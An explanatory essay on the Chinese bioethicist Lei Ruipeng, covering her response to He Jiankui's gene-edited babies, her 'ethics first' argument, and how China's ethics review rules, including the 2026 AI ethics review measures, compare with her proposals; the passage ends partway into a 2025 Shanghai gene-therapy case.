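# Lei Ruipeng on the ethics governance of AI and emerging technologies in China

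## Lei Ruipeng's career and the gene-editing case behind her best-known work

Lei Ruipeng (雷瑞鹏) is a Chinese bioethicist and a professor at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu. She works on ethics governance, meaning the laws, review bodies, training and professional norms that guide the ethics of research. She writes mostly about biotechnology, especially gene editing, and less about AI. Her best-known texts respond to the biophysicist He Jiankui's announcement in November 2018 that the world's first gene-edited babies had been born. His project exposed serious weaknesses in how China oversaw research.

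### Career and main works

Lei's first degree was in science. According to her official UESTC profile, *Lei Ruipeng*, she taught for four years at a college for petroleum workers in Henan before taking a master's degree in philosophy. In 2001 she became a lecturer at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, where she stayed for 22 years, finishing her doctorate in 2005 and becoming a full professor in 2015. Between 2003 and 2005 she held a fellowship at Harvard University, in an international programme on the ethics of biomedical and health research. Wang (2019) describes her as executive director of the Wuhan university's bioethics centre in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, a news item from the university.

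She moved to Chengdu in 2023. UESTC's *Shenzhen Tech Bureau Delegation Led by Li Weiwei Visits AI-HSS* (2026) gives her present title as vice dean of the Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences (AI-HSS). According to UESTC's *About AI-HSS*, the institute was founded in December 2024 and covers fields from the ethics of science to mathematical economics. When officials from Shenzhen's science bureau visited in May 2026, Lei described how the university handles ethics review in AI, quantum technology and biomedicine.

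Her books include *Xenotransplantation: Philosophical Reflection and Ethical Issues* (on animal-to-human transplants), *Gene Editing: Science, Ethics and Governance*, and *Research on Ethical Governance of Emerging Technologies in China*. UESTC's *Dr. Lei Ruipeng* (2025) lists four large projects she has led as chief expert. Two of them, under the state's National Key R&D Program, aim to develop an ethical and policy framework for synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. The third, funded by the National Social Science Fund, is a philosophical study of biobanks, which store human samples and related data. The fourth, for the Guangzhou National Laboratory, is on biomedical big data. None of the four is about AI, but The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, lists robotics among her research topics in *New Hastings Center Fellows Elected*, its announcement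 of her election as a fellow.

She also has practical experience of the system she criticises. According to her UESTC profile, she has been deputy director of the ethics committee of the Wuhan National Biobank since 2019 and joined a World Health Organization working group on the ethics of COVID-19 in 2020.

### Qiu Renzong and the joint texts

Lei has written much of her work on the He case with Qiu Renzong, a senior figure in Chinese bioethics and an emeritus researcher at China's Institute of Philosophy. Qiu won UNESCO's Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science for 2009, and was the first person from China to do so, according to SciDev.Net's *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist* (2010). The prize committee cited his public advocacy as well as his research, according to UN News' *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science*. In 2019 he was director of the Wuhan bioethics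 centre and Lei was its executive director. UESTC's *AI-HSS Holds First Expert/Advisory Committee Appointment Ceremony and Committee Meeting* (2025) lists Qiu among the experts who advised the institute where Lei now works that July.

The first joint response by Lei and Qiu considered here is *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*, which they wrote for the Hastings Center's online forum with Zhai Xiaomei of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and Zhu Wei of Fudan University. In May 2019, *Nature* published "Reboot ethics governance in China", a commentary with Lei as first author and Qiu as corresponding author. That summer, *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (Zhai, Lei and Qiu, 2019) called for careful scrutiny of a wider range of biotechnologies, including stem cells, synthetic biology and xenotransplantation. Lei and Qiu wrote about the court's verdict in January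 2020 and later proposed special protection for the three edited children. The Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *The Ethics of Protecting ‘CRISPR Babies’* (2022) took that proposal as the starting point for an international roundtable.

Lei's other regular collaborator on this subject is Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent in Britain. In *Looking Back into the Future*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) reported on a public discussion they held with He and other Chinese scientists. Zhang and Lei followed it a month later with an essay, *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, which is one of the clearer accounts of how He got past the people who should have stopped him.

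### Ethics review and heritable genome editing

An ethics review committee must approve a study before it starts and should follow it while it runs. Its members read the research plan and the consent form, and can demand changes or refuse approval. Their criteria roughly match the duties that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) set out in *Making sense of it all*, an analysis of the He case: researchers should obtain informed consent, avoid procedures whose risks outweigh the expected benefits, and guard against conflicts of interest.

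China's health ministry created a national expert committee in 2000 to work on review policy and organise training, but the committees of individual institutions did the reviewing (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). This arrangement is weak because a hospital's committee can judge only the applications it receives and depends on those applications being genuine.

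Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in a cell. He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that made such changes much faster and cheaper than earlier methods. When doctors edit a patient's blood or immune cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. But a person who develops from an edited egg, sperm or early embryo may carry the change in most or all cells and may pass it on. Editing these cells or embryos in order to have a child is called heritable genome editing. Scientists can also edit embryos in a laboratory without transferring them to a womb, and Zou and colleagues keep the term "germline genome editing" for that research. Other authors, including Lei and Qiu, sometimes use "germline" for both.

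The distinction mattered in China before He's work became known. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos that could not have developed into children, to study an inherited blood disorder. Many Western scientists objected. Qiu defended the experiment as basic research but held that heritable editing and genetic enhancement should be prohibited. Zou and colleagues call his view representative of many Chinese ethicists.

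### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and the owner or part-owner of several biotechnology companies. In January 2019, the state news agency Xinhua reported that provincial investigators had traced the project back to June 2016, when he secretly began assembling a team. From March 2017 he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not.

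He targeted the gene CCR5, which encodes a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. People with a particular 32-base-pair deletion in this gene have some natural resistance to the virus, and He wanted to give the children this resistance for life. The edit wasn't needed to prevent infection from their fathers, because washing the sperm before fertilisation already does that safely, and He's own team did so. Chen and colleagues add that, according to the data He presented, neither of the twin girls had the intended deletion, and the procedure had altered their DNA in other places as well.

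Zhai, Lei, Zhu and Qiu concluded that He had carried out enhancement, whatever he called it, because the embryos had no defective gene to correct. They thought this mattered morally because a healthy embryo has no disease to weigh the risks against, and the effects of editing it are harder to predict. A reader replied beneath the essay that protection from HIV is plainly disease prevention, and that the better question is whether editing was the best way to achieve it. The reader's argument seems simpler, and it counts against He at least as much, because sperm washing was available and the children therefore stood to gain little from editing while bearing all the risk.

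The ethics approval was irregular, but accounts of how differ somewhat. The provincial investigators said that He forged the review papers. Joy Zhang and Lei write that he used, or fabricated, one hospital's ethics review for work at another. Zou and colleagues also say that an institutional committee did not comply with the regulations. To make the couples appear eligible, the team had healthy people take the blood tests in place of those with HIV, whom Chinese rules barred from assisted reproduction. Zhang and Lei say that He bypassed four institutions, partly because Chinese institutions often had little idea what the others were doing.

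He Jiankui's team gave the consent form the title of an AIDS vaccine study. The form mentioned that the editing might miss its target but did not explain how that could affect a child. Chen and colleagues report that He concealed his business interests from the couples, and found no sign that he told them about the safer alternative. Zhang and Lei thought the form looked more like a business contract, written to protect the researchers from later claims.

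He promised each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, and had them sign a confidentiality agreement. Zhai, Lei, Zhu and Qiu considered the sum an undue inducement, an offer large enough to distort a person's judgement about whether to take part. They held that the payment, the secrecy and the incomplete information together made the consent invalid, and they criticised the provincial announcement for ignoring the consent problem. In 2020 Lei and Qiu described the money as payment for the couples' silence. Either way, it gave people who already faced discrimination because of HIV a strong financial reason not to ask questions or seek advice.

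He announced the twins' birth on YouTube on 25 November 2018. Days later, he disclosed a second pregnancy at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. That pregnancy led to the birth of the third child.

In their essay, Lei, Zhai and Zhu put part of the blame for He Jiankui's conduct on a scientific culture that rewards sensational firsts, and on a Chinese policy that encouraged university scientists to run companies and share the profits with their universities without enough oversight. By their count, he had been running eight companies. One case cannot show how much such incentives contributed, and many scientists under the same policy broke no rules. But the diagnosis explains why Lei's later proposals are mostly about institutions and hardly at all about He.

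### The verdict and what Lei and Qiu made of it

On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen convicted He and two collaborators of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years, and Qin Jinzhou 18 months with a two-year reprieve, according to Kazinform's *Three jailed in China’s ‘gene-edited babies’ trial*, which carried Xinhua's report. JURIST's *Chinese gene-editing scientists convicted of illegal medical practice* (2019) notes that the court sat in closed session. The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* records that He left prison in April 2022.

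Lei and Qiu published their reading of the verdict within days in *Chinese Bioethicists* (2020), which argues, as its subtitle states, that He's crime was more than illegal medical practice. The court had released no interpretation of its own, so they had only Xinhua's summary, which they found ambiguous. They complained that the public had a right to know more.

Lei and Qiu's main regret was the name of the crime. Article 336 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to practise medicine without a licence. The article applied because a clinical trial can count as medical activity, and neither He nor his collaborators had a licence. Lei and Qiu accepted this reasoning, but they called it "ridiculous" that a scandal over the first gene-edited children became, in law, a case about medical licensing.

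The court had little other law to apply. Ethical principles issued by two ministries in 2003 ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they were not legally binding. Lei and Qiu concluded that He Jiankui had violated administrative regulations and ethical norms on gene manipulation, but that these violations were not crimes under Chinese law. Article 336 applies only to people without the required medical licence, so even a fully licensed doctor who implanted an edited embryo would apparently have fallen outside it, though Lei and Qiu did not pursue this point.

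Lei and Qiu also praised the court for listing the ethical and administrative wrongs alongside the crime. They thought this extraordinary and commendable, and took it as a possible attempt to fill the legal gap. Their praise is slightly at odds with their analysis, since a court that punishes conduct no statute has made criminal creates a different problem. Perhaps for that reason, they put more weight on legislation and hoped that bioethicists would have a say in the Civil Code then in draft. They were relieved that the defendants had lawyers and could speak for themselves, and that relatives, journalists and members of the public could attend the sentencing. They also welcomed the penalties outside the criminal law. The National Health Commission banned the three men from assisted reproduction for life, and the science ministry cut them off from public research funds.

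The label may have mattered less to working scientists than to Lei and Qiu. Chinese researchers who spoke to the press expected the prison terms to deter imitators, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. But any deterrence through Article 336 would have come from a charge that did not mention gene editing.

China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, includes provisions on medical and scientific research with human genes and embryos (Chen and Zhang, 2025, *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*). In March 2021, an amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, which closed the gap that Lei and Qiu had described.

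## Her argument that ethical inquiry must come before new technologies, including AI

The 2021 amendment criminalized something He Jiankui had already done. In the summer of 2019, Zhai and colleagues, including Lei, had argued that China should stop making rules after the event. They called their alternative *lunli xianxing* (伦理先行), which they translated as "ethically thinking ahead of action". Later translations use "ethics first". It means that ethical inquiry and provisional rules should come before anyone uses a risky new technology.

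### The 2019 argument

Zhai, Lei and Qiu wrote for a policy magazine, *Issues in Science and Technology*, and did not set out their reasoning in numbered steps. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Emerging technologies can do exceptional good and exceptional harm, and the harm may reach future generations.
2. Nobody can yet predict their effects well.
3. Researchers therefore cannot reliably weigh the risks against the benefits, or tell participants enough for their consent to be valid.
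4. These technologies also raise ethical problems that nobody has faced before.
5. So a country needs tentative rules, based on broad inquiry and ethical debate, before any project begins, and it must revise them as knowledge grows.

Synthetic biology is one of their examples of the first point. It could help meet needs for food, fuel and medicine, but someone could also use it to make a vaccine-resistant virus and start a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza. Their example of the second point is the twins whose genes He Jiankui edited. If the girls never catch HIV, nobody will know whether the editing protected them. Nobody can say whether it made them more vulnerable to other infections, or how it will affect their children.

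The third step is the most open to challenge. Early drug trials also begin with incomplete knowledge, but participants who understand this can still give valid consent. Heritable editing is different because the parents accept unknown risks on behalf of a child and that child's descendants. The argument is therefore stronger for edited embryos than for an experimental treatment that an adult patient can refuse or stop, though the article doesn't make this distinction.

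The argument also has a gap. Ethical debate cannot reveal what an edit does to an embryo, so rules written in advance will reduce the uncertainty only if they govern how scientists gather evidence. Lei and her co-authors partly address this, since they wanted scientists to publish early-stage work and negative results. He Jiankui claimed to have done many animal experiments but published none of the findings. They wrote that if he had, others would have known to watch where his research was heading.

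Zhai and colleagues did not think one set of rules could cover every technology. Their examples support this view, since a rule about informed consent would not stop someone from deliberately building a dangerous virus. They planned to draft recommended regulations for genome editing, stem cells, xenotransplantation, synthetic biology and nanomedicine. The article does not discuss neurotechnology or chimeras (organisms that combine cells from different species), but by the same reasoning each would need its own rules.

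### The proactionary principle and the cost of waiting

Zhai and colleagues contrasted their approach with the proactionary principle, which they described as very permissive towards experiments with new technologies. They accepted that it might suit technologies that people have long experience with. In *Ethical and regulatory issues in human gene editing*, Lei (2020) returned to the same contrast and placed it first among the regulatory questions that gene editing raises.

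The proactionary principle comes from Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He developed it after a meeting in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. In its stronger forms, the precautionary principle requires anyone proposing a possibly harmful activity to show that it is safe, even where science has not settled cause and effect. More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) moves the burden of proof to those who want restrictions.

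His main reason is that restrictions also do harm, which regulators tend to overlook. He argues that wide use of the precautionary principle in the past would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. It would also slow economic growth, and poorer countries tend to have worse health. People learn about a technology partly by using it, so a ban removes one way of finding out whether the fears were justified. The technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues on his blog, The Technium, that in a fast-changing world, keeping things as they are has downsides that may become visible only over time.

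In the 2008 version of *The Proactionary Principle*, More accepts restrictions on experiments where a harm is both severe and significantly probable, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and narrow. He also wants decision makers to consider the interests of everyone affected, compare the alternatives (including doing nothing) and reconsider their decision later. He Jiankui's experiment, which prompted the 2019 article, would also fail these standards, because he hid it and a safe alternative existed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against More's position.

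The two sides disagree mainly about harms whose probability is unknown. Under More's rule, regulators would put proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones. Opponents of a new way of editing embryos could hardly show that harm is probable before anyone has tried it, so his rule would probably let it go ahead. Zhai, Lei and Qiu would hold it back because the probability of harm is unknown. Their position seems better for heritable editing, because people can learn by acting only if mistakes appear in time to correct them. An edit may take a generation to show its effects, and by then the person's children may carry it too. Compensation and repair, which More prefers to prohibition, would not help much here. He does give extra weight to irreversible harms when choosing among protective measures, and on this point he is closer to his critics than they suggest.

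The 2019 article says that genome editing might cure intractable genetic diseases, but it does not account for the harm to people who would stay ill while experts drafted and debated the rules. Uncertainty about harm cannot justify delay by itself, since the benefits lost through delay are uncertain too. How much harm a delay does depends largely on the alternatives. The couples He Jiankui recruited could have had children safely without editing, so waiting would have done them almost no harm, but the same wait could be disastrous for a patient with a fatal disease and no treatment.

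Someone must also decide when enough is known. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that people's answers tend to follow their interests. In their example, fossil fuel companies gain from acting early and do not bear the full burden of pollution, while people whose water is at risk would rather wait for more certainty. Zhai and colleagues similarly considered scientists as prone as anyone to self-deception when fame and fortune are at stake. They wanted political leaders, researchers, scholars from the humanities and social sciences, and public stakeholders to take part in regulation, but they did not say what evidence would be enough or who would settle a disagreement.

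In *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) proposed working groups for particular technologies within China's national ethics committee. The groups would write the rules and revise them periodically, but the proposal leaves open when a technology may go ahead.

Revising a provisional rule also depends on someone collecting evidence once work has begun. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (on building the capacity for ethics governance), surveyed 313 Chinese organisations engaged in research and innovation. They found some progress, but ethics review was weak and risks were not monitored adequately as they developed. Companies were in particular need of improvement. Under these conditions, a provisional rule could easily become permanent because nobody has the information needed to change it.

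### What Lei has written about AI

Lei's known writing on AI is limited. The main passage is a single paragraph in the 2019 article she wrote with two co-authors, and it deals only with medicine. They used AI to illustrate their claim that emerging technologies bring new ethical problems.

They expected AI to find patterns in large amounts of medical data that would help doctors diagnose disease earlier, prevent it and choose treatments. With public health data, it could help detect and track outbreaks and distribute resources. They also saw two dangers. Some of the data describe human behaviour and sort people by race, gender or income, so predictions based on them can contain racist or sexist assumptions. And past behaviour may be a poor guide to what people will do in an unprecedented event, such as a bioterror attack or an epidemic.

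Both concerns are still reasonable, but this view dates from 2019, before large language models came into medical use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of issues in *医疗领域大模型伦理风险识别、治理及前瞻研究* (on the ethical risks of large models in medicine), including privacy and the changing relations between doctors, patients and machines, as well as algorithmic decisions and social fairness. Zhai, Lei and Qiu also did not include AI among the technologies for which they said they would draft rules, although they had named medical AI among those needing scrutiny.

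Lei has since dealt with AI in her institutional work, including her talk to the Shenzhen officials in May 2026. UESTC's account lists topics such as review standards, risk prevention and ethics courses, but not the standards themselves, so it reveals little about what she thinks AI researchers should or should not do.

She may have written more on the subject in Chinese. Her UESTC profile credits her with over 100 papers but names only one. None of the books it lists is specifically about AI, robots, chimeras or neurotechnology, though her book on the governance of emerging technologies may discuss them.

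The 2019 passage does not mention autonomous AI systems or the possibility of people losing control of them. Lei's omission can't be taken as typical of China, because other Chinese researchers do work on these questions. Tsinghua University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance* (2026) includes extreme risks among its core research areas and describes loss of control as a growing concern.

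Qiu thought that Chinese ethicists had neglected AI. In a discussion published by Jia (2020) in *Research ethics*, he complained that very few of them attended the many international conferences on AI ethics. Two other participants took the idea of "ethical thinking ahead" further than the 2019 article had. The philosopher Duan Weiwen agreed with it and said that before AI comes into wide use, people must be sure whether an algorithm is transparent and interpretable. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist, said that the ethics of AI must cover its whole life cycle, including the finished products. Ethical inquiry before release may not be enough, because developers often update software afterwards and the earlier inquiry may no longer apply to the version in use.

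### A medical example

A hypothetical case shows what putting ethics first could require. Suppose a hospital wants to use software that reads patients' records and picks out who should be scanned for early lung cancer. The developer trained it on ten years of records from large city hospitals. If poorer patients had fewer scans in those years, doctors will have diagnosed fewer cancers among them. The software may then learn to treat poorer patients as low-risk when they are not.

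On Zhai and colleagues' approach, the hospital would need provisional rules for this type of system before installing the software. These might require a silent trial, in which the software makes predictions that doctors do not see. The hospital would compare the predictions with later diagnoses, separately for men and women and for richer and poorer patients. It would also have to scan a sample of the people whom the software had rated low-risk, because the test would otherwise leave out the cancers that doctors used to miss.

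The rules would also need to cover how doctors use the results. Lv and Du (2026), who write about paternalism in medical AI, want patients to take a meaningful part in decisions and doctors to keep a moderate authority that makes up for the machine's limitations. The hospital could therefore leave the choice of a scan to the doctor and patient, and tell patients that software contributed to the advice. It should also decide in advance when to suspend the system, for instance if a new respiratory epidemic changes who comes to the hospital and what their records look like.

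During the silent trial, some patients whose cancer the software would have caught will be diagnosed later. The hospital could limit this by setting the number of cases and the acceptable error rates beforehand, and ending the trial as soon as the software meets them. Lei would probably approve, and the 2019 article doesn't rule it out. There is also good reason to accept a shorter wait because the hospital can switch the software off if it performs badly, which nobody can do with an edited genome.

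Taken literally, the article would also require provincial and national ethics committees to review this project, which seems excessive for one hospital's software. By 2023, Liao and colleagues wanted that kind of extra review only for research on a high-risk list.

### "Ethics first" in central policy

UESTC, Lei's university, claims that her *Nature* commentary of May 2019 proposed the concepts of "science and technology ethics governance" and "ethics first", and that a series of central government documents adopted them. It names one, the 2022 *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, issued by the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the State Council, China's cabinet.

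The language does match, since "ethics first" heads the list of five governance requirements in the Opinions, and the Chinese text in Xinhua's *关于加强科技伦理治理的意见* (2022) has the same four characters, 伦理先行. The dates are also compatible, since the science ministry released a draft in July 2021, more than two years after the commentary, and the final text followed in March 2022.

The final wording is closer to Lei's idea than the draft's. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). There, "ethics first" meant only that ethics should run through all research and development. The final version added "governance at the source" and a focus on prevention. Both versions call for "agile governance", under which officials adjust ethical norms as risks change, much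 as Zhai and colleagues wanted to revise tentative rules. The 2022 text requires an ethical risk assessment or review for scientific and technological activities, and it sets out plans for specific norms for life science, medicine and AI.

The Opinions omit an important part of the 2019 argument by Zhai, Lei and Qiu, who wanted rules for a technology to exist before any project used it. Under the Opinions, a committee can apparently approve a project before the specific norms for its field are written. The Opinions also present ethics as a support for innovation and for China's technological self-reliance, an aim absent from the 2019 article.

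Similar wording does not prove that officials took the idea from Lei. The Opinions name no scholar, and she was not the only person promoting it. Zhai and Qiu were her co-authors in 2019, and Qiu argued for it again in the discussion that Jia published. The vocabulary was also common among scientific advisers before the final text appeared. *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2021), on the ethical problems of AI, was written for a special issue on "science and technology ethics governance". But that issue came out after the ministry's draft, so it is not evidence of where the draft's language came from.

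The He case alone may explain the change of policy. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule*, the forged review papers made the government realise that its ethics review system was inadequate. Xu, Liu and colleagues also connect the new policy with the case in *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, a short account that does not mention Lei. She and her co-authors may well have helped to spread the phrase, since they were prominent and wrote about it early. But UESTC, her employer, cites no drafting record or statement by an official showing that the central authorities adopted it from her.

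## Her proposals for ethics review and what Chinese rules took up

In May 2019, six months after He Jiankui's announcement, Lei published a commentary in *Nature* with Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and Qiu Renzong. Most of it was a practical plan for reorganising oversight, though UESTC remembers it for the phrase "ethics first".

### The commentary of May 2019

Lei and her co-authors thought that Chinese science had encouraged He Jiankui. According to Cohen, in *Chinese bioethicists call for ‘reboot’ of biomedical regulation*, they wrote that researchers who could claim to be first, in Asia or in the world, gained disproportionately in peer review, hiring and funding. They also complained that new methods sometimes reached the clinic without solid basic research behind them. They called the system of oversight, which several ministries shared, "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance",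 and wanted the State Council to take charge instead.

Wang lists their six recommendations:

1. Government departments should write ethical norms and interim rules for technologies such as gene editing and stem cells before anyone develops or uses them, with help from scientists and bioethicists.
2. A national institution should register clinical trials of these technologies. The public should be able to look up the research plan, the ethics approval and basic facts about the researchers.
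3. The National Health Commission should supervise every gene-editing centre and fertility clinic, public or private, and check their ethics approvals and consent procedures.
4. China's academies of sciences and of medical sciences should supply research institutions and possible participants with reliable information about the rules, proper consent and the state of the science.
5. The government should support more training in bioethics for students and researchers, and also for journalists who cover science.
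6. The government should act against discrimination towards disabled people, whom a few scholars had classed as "dysgenic".

The authors considered the sixth a condition for allowing gene editing to develop at all. One reason, given in the Scientific American editorial *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*, is that a belief that disabled people are inferior would bias any attempt to write ethical principles. The editorial also lists the seven fields for which the authors wanted codes of conduct, including neurotechnology and synthetic biology but not AI.

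The plan addresses weak oversight much better than it addresses the rewards for being first. Its severe penalties for breaking the rules would make cheating riskier. But none of the six recommendations, as Wang summarises them, would change how universities hire or how funders choose projects.

Foreign bioethicists admired the authors' frankness. Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin told Cohen it was remarkable that they had published in such a prominent place, and Arthur Caplan of New York University called the article "courageous".

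### Three approvals and a public register

That summer, Zhai and colleagues proposed that scientists should need the consent of their own institution's ethics committee, a provincial or municipal committee, and a national one before starting any project with an emerging biotechnology. The register proposed in *Nature* would let outsiders see what the committees had approved. Qiu told Cohen that it could also publish the results of investigations into misconduct, for which China seemed to have no rules.

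An expert named Li had also proposed review at several levels in China Daily's *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* in February 2019, three months before the commentary. Zhai supported the idea in the same article but said scientists had debated it for some time without agreeing. In Li's version, the level of approval would depend on the risk of the experiment. This seems more workable than three approvals for every project, and it is close to the high-risk list that Lei and Liao later proposed.

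Li believed such a system would have stopped He Jiankui, because national approval for his experiment would have been nearly impossible to get. That is true if he had applied, since the ministries' 2003 principles already ruled out implanting an edited embryo and gave a national committee good reason to refuse. A provincial committee might have caught him earlier by asking the hospital whether its approval was genuine.

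But He Jiankui would have had little reason to apply. In their February 2019 essay for The Hastings Center, Lei and her co-authors quote the provincial investigators' finding that he deliberately dodged supervision and raised the money himself. He had also forged one approval, and could have forged three or gone ahead without any.

A public register would have been harder to avoid if fertility clinics had been required to check it before transferring an embryo. It would also have let people outside the clinics check a project. According to *Expanding the CRISPR Conversation*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology to the summer article, project paperwork shows that an AIDS charity, Bai Hualin, introduced 50 possible participants to He. The charity's staff could have looked up the project and seen that no national committee had approved it.

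He Jiankui could still have falsely registered the project as an AIDS vaccine study, which is what his consent form called it. A committee that only reads documents would not have noticed the substituted blood tests either. Inspectors inside the clinics might have, so the third recommendation matters as much in this case as the extra committees do. Higher committees are more useful when a scientist applies openly and the local committee is too lenient or lacks the expertise to judge the plan.

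### The medical review rules of 2023

In February 2023 the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued new Measures for the Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans, replacing a version from 2016. In an essay written with Joy Zhang for The Hastings Center, Lei says she gave a series of expert consultations during the drafting. This does not show which provisions, if any, came from her.

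Zhang and Lei called the rules arguably the most important and comprehensive national legislation on bioethics in China since 2018. They welcomed the wider scope, which covers human cells, embryos, health records and data as well as experiments on people. The rules apply to universities and hospitals, and to research institutes that work with companies. The rules also call for special caution with reproduction and heritable genome editing.

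Several provisions address what He Jiankui did. Researchers now face penalties for fabricating an ethics review, using one hospital's review for work at another, or failing to report progress to the ethics committee. The rules also state what a consent form must contain and require institutions to fund their ethics committees and provide regular ethics training. Lei and her co-authors had called for such penalties and training in 2019. She and Zhang do not list approval by provincial and national committees among the gains.

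Their first criticism was that the rules do not directly address privately funded research. In Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* (2023), Zhang warned that privately funded researchers could bypass rules that bind publicly funded ones. This gap is worrying because He Jiankui funded his own project. But implanting an edited embryo requires a clinic, and the rules cover medical institutions regardless of who funds the work. The gap therefore seems wider for companies that work with health data or stored samples without needing a hospital.

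The second criticism concerns Article 32, which exempts some research from ethics review. The exemption covers publicly available data, anonymised biological information and existing samples used within the original consent, but not embryos or reproductive research. Zhang and Lei accepted that this was safe for now, since the research would take place in institutions with their own codes of conduct, but feared that it would become a loophole as research moved elsewhere. For instance, a company that trains diagnostic software on anonymised patient records might claim the exemption even if the records were biased. Some exemption may be justified, because reviewing every harmless reuse of data leaves committees less time for dangerous experiments. A narrower exemption could still require review when the results will guide treatment.

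Their third criticism is that the rules require researchers to record their projects in a national database but not to register them. Recording (*bei'an*, 备案) means only submitting a file. Registration, as Zhang and Lei use the word, means that someone must examine the file and approve it. He Jiankui had submitted a record of his gene-editing research to a Chinese database, and no authority reviewed it.

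Zhang and Lei concluded that a database does not in itself help to prevent or identify misconduct. This is a little too strong, because if the public can search the records, a colleague or journalist may notice a suspicious project that officials miss. That was partly the purpose of an open register in 2019. But this kind of detection depends on luck, unlike a review before the work begins.

### The general rules and the AI rules

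Later in 2023 ten Chinese bodies, led by the science ministry, issued trial rules for science and technology as a whole. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, every organisation whose research may raise ethical problems must set up a review committee. Research that needs review includes the genetic engineering of human germ cells, brain implants that connect to computers, AI models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life.

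In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued more detailed trial rules for AI. According to Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the project leader applies to the organisation's own AI ethics committee, which must include experts in AI technology, ethics and law. The application describes the algorithms and data, assesses the ethical risks and includes a plan for emergencies. At least five members meet to consider it, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. Members assess fairness, privacy and transparency, among other things, and whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation. The committee must review approved projects again, generally at least once a year.

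An organisation without a suitable committee can turn to an outside service centre, which local authorities or ministries may set up. This could help small companies that cannot find enough qualified reviewers.

Three kinds of AI development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
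- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

These are essentially the types already singled out in the general rules of 2023. Hospital software that advises a doctor would probably not need the second review, but software that ordered treatment by itself might. The second type shows that the agencies are concerned with political stability as well as harm to individuals. Lei's proposals for review aimed to protect patients and research participants.

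The organisation applies for the second review to provincial authorities or, if it belongs to the central state, to a ministry. An expert group then checks whether the first committee's opinion was sound. This resembles the higher-level approval that Zhai, Lei and Qiu wanted, but it adds one level instead of two. The first committee also keeps the final decision, although it must base this on the experts' opinion.

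Under Article 26, a system may skip the second review if it already needs government filing or approval and that process covers ethics. The article mentions generative AI, algorithmic recommendation and deep synthesis (the technology behind deepfakes), so many of the most widely used AI products could avoid review by the extra experts. This prevents duplicated work if the officials handling the filing or approval examine the ethics properly, but the exception does not require them to have the same expertise.

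The reviewers' independence is also limited. Organisations must take effective measures to let their committees work independently, but they also appoint and fund those committees. A committee may invite outside advisers with no direct interest in the project, but the advisers cannot vote. A service centre works on commission from the organisations whose projects it reviews, so it may want to keep them as clients. The rules do forbid a centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project.

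In a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, a bioethicist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine argued that people with conflicts of interest should not sit on oversight bodies, even if they disclose them. She also wanted the "public stakeholders" whom Zhai, Lei and Qiu had mentioned without defining to include ordinary citizens. The AI rules encourage public participation in ethics education but do not reserve a place for the public in the second review.

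Organisations must enter their committees and the projects that need a second review on a national platform, and report on them each year. The ministries share this information with one another, but the AI rules do not provide for public access to it or require an official to approve the entries. By Lei's definition, this is closer to recording than to registration, although outside experts will usually have examined the projects already.

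No available evidence connects Lei with the drafting of the general rules or the AI rules. Both sets of rules resemble her proposals in some respects, but so did Li's suggestion of February 2019. The national level she proposed has become harder to build. China founded a national science ethics committee in 2020, but Joy Zhang writes in *China's ethics guidelines* (2024) that it lost its administrative function in 2023.

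### The death in Shanghai

A recent case tested hospital review in a way that He Jiankui's had not, because this time a committee had actually given its approval. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died in Shanghai after experimental gene editing. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development that is not usually life-threatening, and her symptoms were fairly mild. Her parents had approached Qiu Zilong, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school (not the bioethicist Qiu Renzong). His team designed a treatment to correct a single letter of her DNA, using viruses to carry the editing tool into her brain. The treatment was not meant to make any change her children could inherit.

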